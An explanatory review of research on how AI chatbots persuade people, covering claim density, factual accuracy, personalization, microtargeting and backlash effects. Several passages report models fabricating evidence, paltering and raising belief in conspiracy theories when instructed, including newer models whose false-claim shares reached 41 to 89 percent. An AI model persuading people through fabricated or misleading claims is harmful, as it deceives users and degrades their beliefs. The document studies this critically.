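Restricting the AI's message length and speed reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. The limits did not affect its skill at choosing words or reading its partner, so if the AI had been better than the debaters at either, it should have kept part of its lead. At the same length and speed, the models seem to have argued about as well as coached debaters.

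The test cannot isolate the effect of information, however, because a slow partner with little to say also makes the conversation worse in other ways. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well their partner understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7. This suggests that information mattered most, but the other changes may also have reduced AI's persuasive effect.

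### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it makes. They used an automated system to extract and check the claims in each conversation, then compared the average number of claims in 13 experimental conditions with the average persuasive effect. A logarithmic curve accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and it fitted about equally well for the human conditions alone and the AI conditions alone. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

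Other explanations for AI's advantage had less support. A more confident tone does not explain it, because AI used fewer words of strong conviction than humans did. Humans who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were also no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

The *R*² of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it seems because it describes 13 averages, which hide nearly all the differences between individual participants. Conditions with more claims also differed in who was arguing and how fast, so the number of claims could partly be a proxy for something else that the persuaders who made more claims did well.

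Hackenburg and colleagues also list three reasons why messages with more claims might be more persuasive, but say they cannot distinguish between them using their data. Each reason has a different implication for saturation.

Each claim might make a message slightly more persuasive. If so, adding claims would keep helping as long as the persuader had relevant new ones to make and the reader had the patience to read them.

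Alternatively, most claims might do nothing, and a longer list might persuade more only because it is more likely to include one that a particular listener cares about. If each claim has a 5 percent chance of being such a claim, a list of 12 has a 46 percent chance of including at least one, a list of 37 has an 85 percent chance, and a list of 114 has a more than 99 percent chance. In that case, the persuasive effect of a longer list could not exceed the effect of finding the right argument.

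Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the arguments themselves. Padding would then work nearly as well as evidence, at least on people who weren't thinking carefully.

The earlier experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provide better causal evidence, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models' instructions. The information prompt, which asked for many facts, was the most effective of the eight sets of instructions. Its average effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The next-best instruction beat the plain one by 1.4 points. Telling a model to imitate deep canvassing made it less persuasive, but this is poor evidence about human canvassers because a chatbot has no personal experiences to exchange.

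Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, by 0.30 points per additional claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effects across all randomized conditions, and 75 percent among models with their developers' own training.

The reward model made open-weight models 2.3 points more persuasive, with only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims account for about 0.35 points, or 15 percent of the gain. Unless the extra claims were unusually persuasive, most of the gain must have come from better replies with about the same number of claims.

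### What another claim is worth

The restricted AI gives a rough idea of how quickly the returns diminish. It made about 12 claims per conversation and the unrestricted AI about 37. Suppose that the whole difference of 4.2 points came from those claims and that the curve is logarithmic, *E* = *a* + *b*·ln *q*. Then

*b* = 4.2 / ln(37/12) ≈ 3.7

One more claim adds *b*/*q* points, which is about 0.31 at 12 claims and 0.10, about a third as much, at 37. These figures are only illustrative, because the limits also changed the length and speed of the messages.

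On the same logarithmic curve, doubling the number of claims adds 2.6 points. Coached debaters made 54 percent more claims, so the curve predicts a gain of 1.6 points. They gained 1.0, well within the margin of error. The lack of a detectable gain from coaching therefore does not contradict the claim-density account.

The curve's estimate of 0.31 points per claim at 12 claims also closely matches the 0.30 in the *Levers* experiments, but this is partly luck. Models in those experiments averaged only 5.6 claims per conversation, and at that number the curve predicts 0.67 points per claim. The two projects may have counted claims differently, or the true curve may be less steep than a logarithm when there are few claims.

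The results do not show whether there is a ceiling. A saturating curve that starts at zero and passes through the same two data points would level off at 17.5 points.

| Claims per conversation | Effect on the logarithmic curve (points) | Effect on the saturating curve (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 37 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 74 | 16.5 | 15.5 |
| 114 | 18.1 | 16.2 |

The curves differ by only a point even at twice the number of claims the unrestricted AI made. Researchers would need conversations with well over 100 claims to tell them apart clearly. At the unrestricted AI's rate of about 48 words per claim, the AI would have to write some 5,400 words, which would take more than 20 minutes to read. Few people would finish, and those who did would be unusual. So reading speed may limit this kind of persuasion before any psychological ceiling does.

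### Removing facts and shortening replies

Experiments that remove facts from persuasive messages show that the facts matter. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the United States, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits.

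The first version of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) relied on correlations to show which of the models' strategies worked. In the peer review file, a referee objected and asked for experiments that varied the strategies. The published version includes two, in Canada and Poland, that randomly assigned some of the chatbots to argue without facts and evidence. The news service Science in Poland reports that this cut the persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. With facts, the effect in both countries was about three times as large as in the United States.

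The results for voting intentions are less consistent. Conversations in favor of the Canadian Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share of people who intended to vote for him by 7.2 percentage points with facts and 2.5 without. But Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the strategies for conversations in favor of his opponent, Mark Carney, or for voting intentions in the first round of Poland's election. Voting intentions change less often than ratings of candidates, so these comparisons could easily miss a real difference.

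Persuasive effects vary at least as much between topics as between strategies. Similar chatbots moved opinion several times as far on a drug measure as on Harris and Trump. Bartels's model predicts this difference if voters were more certain about the candidates than about the measure.

Removing facts altogether is a different test from reducing their number. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did both in *Just the Facts*. They recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and had GPT-4 argue against it. With ordinary instructions, the conversation reduced belief by 10.9 points from a starting level of about 80. When told not to use evidence or reasoning, GPT-4 used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

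Another group talked with a version of GPT-4 that had instructions to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive.

| Version of GPT-4 | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 1,226 | 26.2 | 10.9 |
| Short replies | 588 | 17.7 | 13.8 |

Halving the length of the replies did not detectably reduce persuasion, and the short replies did slightly better. This is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI persuades through volume. But Costello and colleagues note that they could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, and the logarithmic curve above predicts a loss of 1.5 points from making 17.7 claims instead of 26.2. Their estimate, after adjusting for initial belief, ranges from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 6.9, so the predicted loss is at the edge of that range.

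The short replies also preserved most of the evidence. GPT-4 shortened its replies mainly by dropping friendly remarks and attempts to find common ground, so it used 52 percent fewer words but made only 32 percent fewer claims. The experiment shows that long replies are unnecessary, but it reduced the number of facts too little to reveal much about their value.

Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence may matter more than the amount, which resembles the second of the three explanations for claim density. A second experiment, with GPT-5.2, fits this idea. A single message written in response to the participant's own reasons had an estimated 79 percent of the effect of a full conversation (interval 58 to 101). People who said they had already heard many arguments against their theory changed their beliefs about as much as people who hadn't. Either hearing earlier arguments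 had not made new ones less effective, or GPT-5.2 found arguments they hadn't heard.

The information prompt also fails with some models. Chen and colleagues found that it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 less persuasive. This suggests that more claims don't always help, although the prompt may have failed to increase the number of claims or may have displaced something more useful, such as GPT-5's appeals to take action.

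There is therefore much better evidence that the first dozen claims add to persuasion than that the third dozen do. Two studies have found that a model loses most of its persuasive effect, at least on some outcomes, when it has to argue without facts. The evidence that 37 claims persuade more than 12 comes mainly from one experiment, which also changed the pace of the conversation.

### Persuasion and accuracy

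A persuader who needs more claims can run out of true ones. In the *Levers* experiments, 81 percent of the models' claims were more accurate than not, but the settings that increased persuasion usually reduced accuracy. With the information prompt, 62 percent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent with other prompts. Overall, this version was about 13 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version.

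The number of accurate claims also rose, which these percentages don't show. The March model made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 without it. It therefore made about twice as many accurate claims and more than four times as many inaccurate ones, so a listener could come away with both more correct information and more false beliefs.

False claims may have been a side effect of making more claims, not a cause of the added persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that once they accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Telling one model to fabricate information also did not make it more persuasive, but this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand,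 who co-wrote both the *Levers* study and the election experiments, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

False claims also seem to be no less compelling than accurate ones. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People felt that they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (*R*² = 0.75) than the total number of claims (*R*² = 0.89). Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend less on its audience than on the people who build and deploy it.

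Policy questions usually have some true facts on both sides. Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because most of the true facts are on one side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o.

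| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

These are changes from before to after the conversation, without a control group, though earlier experiments of this kind found almost no change in control groups. Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o promoted the theories about as effectively as it debunked them, and participants rated its arguments as stronger when it was promoting a theory. But debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, it moved 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent for promotion.

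The accuracy instruction cut the effect of promotion by more than 60 percent and barely changed the effect of debunking. Part of the drop came from conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory and often argued against it. But even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64 percent of the standard version's.

The number of claims does not easily explain this result. GPT-4o made about 12 relevant, checkable claims per conversation with the accuracy instruction and about 13 without it, yet it was much less persuasive with the instruction, so the content of the claims must have mattered. The three experiments recruited participants separately, which makes this comparison weaker than a randomized one, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The result also suggests that fabrication added nothing in the *Levers* experiment because there was already enough real evidence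 to use.

When the model promoted conspiracy theories, belief in them rose by 4.6 points on average even when it was instructed to be accurate. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for instance by leaving out context or placing two facts side by side to imply a connection. Checking each claim separately would not catch it. After a second conversation rebutted the first model's false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

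The fourth experiment tested newer models with their usual safeguards and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. Among these three, the more persuasive models made a smaller share of false claims (41 percent for Claude, 82 percent for Grok and 89 percent for Gemini). GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

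People were more cautious about what they would say in public. Before and after the conversation, each participant wrote a social media post about the theory and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people willing to post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion increased it by less than 9 points with every model, and none of the increases was statistically significant, even though Claude and Grok had raised private belief by more than 20 points.

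## What personalization adds

If a list of facts persuades mainly because one of them matters to the listener, a persuader who knew the listener well could use only that fact. Most experiments, however, have found that personalization adds little. In the largest test of conversations with AI, personal data added less than half a point on a 0–100 scale. The main exception is an experiment with political advertisements, in which matching the ad to one trait of the viewer raised its effect by as much as 70 percent.

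### When tailoring can pay

The effect of message *j* on person *i* is the sum of four parts:

*Eᵢⱼ* = *μ* + *mⱼ* + *pᵢ* + *xᵢⱼ*

Here *μ* is the average effect across all messages and people. The message part, *mⱼ*, is how much better message *j* works on people in general than the average message does. The person part, *pᵢ*, is how much more person *i* responds to messages in general than the average person does. The interaction, *xᵢⱼ*, is how much better message *j* works on person *i* than you would expect from *μ*, *mⱼ* and *pᵢ* alone.

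Only the interaction gives a persuader a reason to send different people different messages. A large person part is a reason to choose carefully whom to contact, but everyone contacted should still get the same message.

Suppose half of an audience is younger and half is older, and a campaign has two messages. The table gives their effects in points, first with a large interaction between message and age, and then with none.

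| Message | Younger, large interaction | Older, large interaction | Younger, no interaction | Older, no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In both cases, A averages 5 points and B averages 3, and younger people respond 2 points more than older people on average. With no interaction, A is better for everyone, so knowing people's ages doesn't help the campaign choose a message. Knowing their ages does help a campaign that can reach only half of the audience, because A moves younger people by 6 points instead of the average 5. With the large interaction, the campaign should send A to younger people and B to older people. The average effect is then 6 points, one more than if everyone got A.

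Personalization helps only if the interaction is larger than the message part. In the example, the interaction adds or subtracts 2 points, while the message part adds or subtracts 1. If the interaction were only half a point, A would still beat B among older people, by 3.5 points to 2.5. The campaign also has to know which age group each person belongs to. Even with the 2-point interaction, a campaign that guesses people's age group correctly less than 75 percent of the time would do better to send everyone A.

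How much targeting appears to add also depends on what researchers compare it with. In the example with the large interaction, targeting has an average effect of 6 points.

| Comparison | Average effect (points) | Apparent gain from targeting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the best single message | 5 | 1 |
| Everyone gets a message at random | 4 | 2 |
| Each group gets the other group's message | 2 | 4 |

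A campaign with no personal data can still test its messages and send everyone the best one, so measuring what personalization adds requires a comparison with that message. Many studies use a baseline that is easier to beat. For example, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, trained a model to match five anti-Biden advertisements to viewers and compared its choices with random ones. Such a model could beat random choice just by avoiding the weakest advertisement.

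### Parallel persuasion

In his 2023 book *Persuasion in Parallel*, Alexander Coppock argues that different kinds of people, including groups that disagree, tend to move in the same direction by similar amounts when they receive the same political information. If Democrats start at 70 and Republicans at 30, a message might move them to 75 and 35, leaving the gap unchanged. Argyle and colleagues note that this research concerns messages without strong cues about which group is sending them.

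If every message moves every group equally, the person part and the interaction are both zero at the level of groups, and data on group membership are useless for persuasion. Some messages do affect groups differently, such as the leaflets about North Carolina's governor that moved many white voters in the opposite direction from the one intended. But a test of one leaflet cannot show whether those voters would have responded better to a different one.

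Groups can also move in parallel while the individuals within them respond differently. Suppose that the message parts have a standard deviation of *τ*, that the interactions have a standard deviation of *σ*, and that both follow bell curves. A persuader with perfect knowledge, choosing the best of *n* messages for each person, would beat the best single message by

gain = *c*(*n*)·(√(*τ*² + *σ*²) − *τ*)

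where *c*(*n*) is the same multiplier as in the best-of-*n* formula. With 10 messages and a *τ* of 1 point, the gain is 0.64 points if *σ* is also 1 point, but only 0.07 points if *σ* is 0.3. Small interactions are therefore almost worthless, even to a persuader who knows them exactly.

### Choosing among ready-made advertisements

*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that targeting works. It compares targeting with the best single message, which is the right comparison. Its survey experiments, run in 2022, covered universal basic income and an immigration bill, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021. More than 23,000 people either watched one of many video advertisements or received only basic information about the policy, according to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not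 the way people think*. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which advertisement would work best on whom.

More than 5,000 new participants then saw a random advertisement, the best one overall, or the one the model selected for them, while a control group again got only basic information. Targeting by a single trait, such as party, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Using more traits, up to four, added nothing further. The advantage of targeting varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

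Extra traits may have failed to help because too few people shared each combination of traits to estimate their responses well. Four traits with three levels each make 81 combinations. A sample of 23,000 people would average only 284 per combination, before the researchers divided them among two policies and many advertisements. A model can pool similar people, but its predictions for rare combinations will still be noisy. Traits also overlap, so knowing someone's ideology adds little once you know their party.

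More traits did help in at least one consumer study, *Micro-targeting consumers to reduce consumptive externalities*, which examined messages about energy-efficient light bulbs. Choosing each person's message by 20 traits lowered the average energy intensity of the bulbs people chose to 1.84, compared with 1.88 for the best single message, an improvement of only about 2 percent. With 10 traits, the average fell by only 0.01. The limit of one useful trait therefore does not apply in every case.

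### Messages written for one person

Tappin and colleagues measured who responded to each advertisement, whereas a language model that writes a new message for each reader has to guess what will move that reader. Professionals guess poorly, and Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, attributes this partly to highly political campaign staff mistaking what works on them for what works on swing voters.

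*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested GPT-4's tailored messages on 8,587 Americans. For most participants, GPT-4 received between one and nine facts about the person, such as age, religion, occupation and party, and wrote a 200-word message that used these facts without mentioning them. Other participants got a generic message or one tailored to incorrect facts. The table gives the effects in points relative to a control group that read nothing.

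| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to correct facts | Tailored to incorrect facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages did no better than the generic ones, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. The p-value for the average difference implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so tailoring could have helped by at most a little under one point.

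On NATO, messages tailored with correct facts about the reader beat those tailored with incorrect ones by nearly five points, so the fit between message and reader mattered there. But the generic message beat both. In tailoring its messages, GPT-4 seems to have left out arguments that would have worked on almost anyone. Hackenburg and Margetts also suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what groups believe, or reduce a varied group to its most common opinion. A message for a typical Democrat could then seem stereotyped to many Democrats.

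More facts did not clearly help. Each additional fact was associated with a gain of 0.13 points, which could easily be chance. But if that estimate were right, going from one fact to nine would add about a point, so the experiment doesn't establish that extra facts are useless. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree with their critics that their result does not rule out AI improving personalized persuasion.

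In May 2024, Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments with GPT-4, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and the other with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. Every persuasive message argued against the participant's own position. Most versions moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message did about as well as the generic one. The samples were large enough to detect a difference of about two points. The conversations also used personal data, so combining tailoring with interaction brought no clear gain either.

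Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarize the main argument of each message in one sentence. The summaries of the generic and tailored versions overlapped heavily, so tailoring had changed the presentation much more than the argument. They intended this, so that differences in argument quality wouldn't distort the comparison. But it makes their experiments a weak test of whether choosing a different argument for each person is more persuasive.

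Their subgroup results fit parallel persuasion. Some groups moved more than others, and liberals were easier to move to a conservative position on classrooms than on immigration. But within each group, no type of message did significantly better than the rest. This is the pattern we would expect if persuasion varied by person without an interaction between person and message type, though some subgroups had only about 50 people per message type, too few to reveal a modest interaction.

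### Personal data in conversations

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data:

- giving the model the participant's starting attitude and written explanation of it
- fine-tuning the model on conversations, about half of which came with this information and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI
- giving all of these data to the reward model that chose among draft replies

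Overall, personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than one point in any experiment. The interval excludes zero, but the gain is less than 5 percent of the average effect of a conversation and less than a fifth of what the information prompt added.

The comparison measures only the value of having the data in advance. A chatbot without a profile can still respond to what a participant reveals about herself when she types an objection, so both groups had conversations that adapted to them. A chatbot that ignored participants' replies might have done much worse.

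The small gain also helps test the idea that a chatbot persuades by eventually making a claim the listener cares about. If each claim again has a 5 percent chance of being the right one, a chatbot that makes the average 5.6 claims would find it in about 25 percent of conversations. If personal data doubled each claim's chance, that share would rise to about 45 percent, and persuasion would increase by more than three quarters. The actual gain was less than 5 percent, which each claim's chance could produce by rising from 5 percent to about 5.3. Either the personal data barely helped the models find the right claim, or finding it isn't the main way they persuade.

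The best-known result in favor of personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes on topics such as school uniforms. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The next table shows how much each kind of opponent changed the odds of greater agreement with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent who had no personal data.

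| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |

The 81 percent figure compares GPT-4 with humans, so it combines the effect of personal data with any general advantage GPT-4 had. The direct comparison is between GPT-4 with and without the data. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was statistically significant (P = 0.04), but in September 2026 they corrected a calculation error. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) report that personal data raised the odds by 49 percent, with an interval from −3 to +128 percent and a P-value of 0.07. They now say this comparison alone cannot establish that personalization helped.

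The corrected result is still compatible with a large benefit, and the setting may have favored personalization. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had little room to cover many arguments and more to gain from choosing the right ones. But its writing style was very similar with and without personal data, and there were only 150 debates of each kind. If attitudes vary by 15 to 20 points after adjusting for starting views, detecting a gain as small as 0.43 points would take roughly 19,000 to 34,000 people per group, so a study of this size would usually miss it.

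### Matching messages to personality

Demographic data may be a poor guide to what persuades people, so some researchers have matched messages to psychological traits. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages for people with particular traits, including iPhone advertisements for extraverts and introverts. In one study, participants rated messages that matched their political ideology as more persuasive and were willing to donate more to politicians who used such messages. A one-standard-deviation increase in a participant's liberalism added about $2 out of $100 to the donation for a politician with a liberal message rather than a conservative one. Two of the messages' moral themes, fairness and loyalty, produced most of the effect.

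Liberals and conservatives preferred different messages, which is evidence of an interaction. But a liberal message was compared with a conservative one, not with the single message that works best across everyone. In the invented example above, comparing with the wrong message makes targeting look four times as valuable as it is. People can also rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds.

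The same objections apply to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024). In four studies, they found a consistent advantage for advertisements that matched people's personalities. They call the effects "rather small" but argue that small effects matter at scale. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. They counted people as persuaded if they rated the advertisement's persuasiveness above the middle of a five-point scale, so the number does not estimate changed votes. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, that the advantage persisted when a pop-up told people about the targeting.

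### Longer histories and signals from the body

A chatbot could learn much more about someone from months of conversation than from six demographic facts. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this situation than earlier experiments, though it studied advice and not political persuasion. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a profile from a long survey, and a third had no personal data.

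Participants noticed the personalization, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of overreliance. After the first session, people with either personalized version were 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations less inclined to take its advice. The version with memory had no personal data to use yet, so such data cannot explain its drop. Akbulut and colleagues suspect the instructions to personalize were the cause. As with GPT-4's tailored messages, trying to personalize may itself make a chatbot less persuasive, and good data would have to make up for that loss before it added any benefit.

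The gap narrowed over the five days, especially for the version with the survey profile. The rate at which people disclosed personal information also rose faster with the version that had memory, and people accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions. The researchers had not planned these last two comparisons, so they are only tentative evidence. But if memory leads people to reveal more, the value of personalization could grow over months, which a five-day study cannot show.

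A chatbot could also adapt to a person's momentary state. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people each held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. The chatbot received these measurements in two of the conversations. In those two conversations, people moved 0.57 points further toward its position on a seven-point scale than in the other two (interval 0.06 to 1.07), or about 10 points on a 0–100 scale.

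That would be more than twenty times the gain from personal data in the *Levers* experiments, which is a reason to be suspicious of a result from 24 people. Wei and colleagues also changed both the data and the instructions. Only the chatbot with measurements was told to infer the person's state and choose a tone to suit it, and it asked fewer questions. Its more assertive style could have caused the gain, whatever the measurements showed. Giving the chatbot another person's heart rate, with the same instructions, would separate the two explanations.

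Other work has tested long histories and rich profiles on benchmarks. *MERIT* (2026) describes a memory system that records which strategies have worked on a person and why, for use over interactions lasting years. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) uses a language model to score persuasive dialogues. Access to a client's full profile made persuaders significantly more successful. As dialogues got longer, overall persuasion scores kept rising after personalization scores had leveled off. But if the client is a model following a written profile, that profile predicts the client's reactions far better than any database predicts a real person's.

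An adequate test on people would need months of each participant's real conversations. Researchers could randomly give a chatbot the participant's own history, a stranger's history or none, and compare all three with the best generic approach. The difference in persuasive effect between the participant's own history and the stranger's would show the value of knowing the person. Because the model would be told to personalize in both cases, this difference would not depend on whether that instruction helps or hurts.

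## Backlash and resistance to persuasion

Telling a chatbot to personalize its messages can make it less persuasive, so extra effort to persuade doesn't always help. If enough pressure moved people away from a message's position, the response curve would turn downward, like the inverted U described earlier.

Backlash occurs when a message moves someone's opinion away from the position it promotes. For example, a voter who resents a canvasser might come to like the canvasser's candidate less. She might instead keep her opinion of the candidate but think less of the campaign, or refuse to talk the next time someone knocks. Those reactions also hurt the campaign, but they don't show that its argument failed.

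### The backfire effect

The best-known evidence of backlash comes from a study of factual corrections, *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). Participants read mock news articles that contained a politician's misleading claim, and some of the articles also included a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect. They suggest that people think of counterarguments to unwelcome facts, and that those who think of enough of them end up with more reasons for their old belief than before.

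They predicted backfire only among people whose ideology favored the false claim. Their model gives the effect of a correction on false belief as *β₁* + *β₃*·*I*, where *I* is a person's ideology on a scale from liberal to conservative. A negative effect means the correction worked, zero means people resisted it, and a positive effect means it backfired. The finding therefore depends on *β₃*, the difference in effect between ideological groups, which takes a much larger sample to estimate than an average effect does.

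*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that backfired. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives. Poynter (2016) reported that an earlier version of the study, with 36 issues, found one backfire, on Iraq's weapons. The original backfire result may therefore have been real for that issue at that time, but it did not generalize well to other corrections.

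Even if the backfire theory is right, it doesn't predict a curve that rises and then falls. Nyhan and Reifler expected people to give in eventually if the unwelcome information was plentiful or clear enough. A 2010 experiment by Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson looked for the dose at which people give in. Small doses had no distinguishable effect, and large doses moved people toward the evidence, as Guess and Coppock (2018) point out in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* More information therefore seems to reverse any backlash that does occur in such cases.

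### Experiments designed to provoke backlash

People can accept a correction without changing their opinion of a policy, so Guess and Coppock measured opinions too. They looked for backlash among people who received evidence against their own side, the group in which theories most strongly predict it.

In a June 2016 experiment, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, 2,122 Americans saw graphs from an invented study of gun laws. Their views on specific gun policies hardly moved. But evidence against gun control reduced the share of gun-control supporters who wanted stricter laws by about 7 percentage points, the opposite of backlash.

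In the second experiment, 1,169 people watched two videos about the minimum wage. Seeing two videos against an increase, rather than one from each side, lowered supporters' preferred minimum wage by $1.70. Seeing two in favor raised opponents' preferred minimum wage by $0.60, but this effect fell just short of statistical significance.

The third experiment adapted a 1979 study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which students who read mixed evidence on the death penalty said their views had become more extreme. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned two research reports to each of 686 participants, who then rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that the death penalty reduces crime. The average was 3.13 after two inconclusive reports, 3.81 after one favorable and one inconclusive report, and 4.13 after two favorable ones. The second favorable report seems to have added less than the first, but the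 margin of error is too large to be sure. The average was 3.11 after one report that the death penalty increases crime and 3.27 after two, and neither clearly differs from 3.13.

Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 estimates for supporters and opponents were in the expected direction. This is weaker evidence than 24 independent estimates would provide, because each participant answered two of the outcome questions. An average can also hide a minority who moved the opposite way. If many people had done so, opinions should have become more spread out. Guess and Coppock found no increase in spread for gun control or the death penalty. They found some for the minimum wage, but this could also have happened because the videos moved some people further than others in the same direction.

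They also used a machine-learning method to estimate each person's response, and reported that 93 percent of people would respond to supporting information in the expected direction. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* notes, however, that repeated runs give between 97.7 and 99.6 percent. Such methods pull individual estimates toward the average, so the method itself produces some of that agreement.

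### The Wisconsin canvass

A large field experiment, by contrast, found some evidence of backlash. In October 2008, a liberal organization randomly assigned 56,000 Wisconsin voters to different combinations of home visits, phone calls and mail supporting Barack Obama, or to no contact. Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2016), in *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded*, analyzed a telephone survey that recorded the preferences of 12,442 of these voters. Support for Obama was 1.6 percentage points lower among people assigned to a visit than among the rest (interval −3.6 to 0.5).

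Canvassers reached only about 20 percent of the people on their list. If those conversations caused the whole difference, they reduced support by about 8 percentage points among the people reached. The true reduction was probably smaller, because canvassers also left leaflets where nobody answered.

The visits also affected who answered the survey. The overall response rate was 22.2 percent with or without a visit, but a visit reduced the rate by 3.9 percentage points among people who had not voted in any recent election and raised it by 2.9 points among those who had voted in exactly four.

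Such changes can create a false effect. For example, two groups of 1,000 voters might each be split evenly between Obama and McCain. In the group without visits, 111 supporters of each candidate answer the survey. In the other group, the visits change nobody's mind, but they lead four fewer Obama supporters and four more McCain supporters to answer. Obama supporters then make up 107 of the 222 respondents, or 48.2 percent, so the visits seem to have lowered his support by 1.8 percentage points.

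Bailey and colleagues showed that this problem was real by checking public turnout records. Visits seemed to raise turnout by 1.5 percentage points among survey respondents but had no detectable effect among all 56,000 voters. Candidate choice cannot be checked this way because the ballot is secret.

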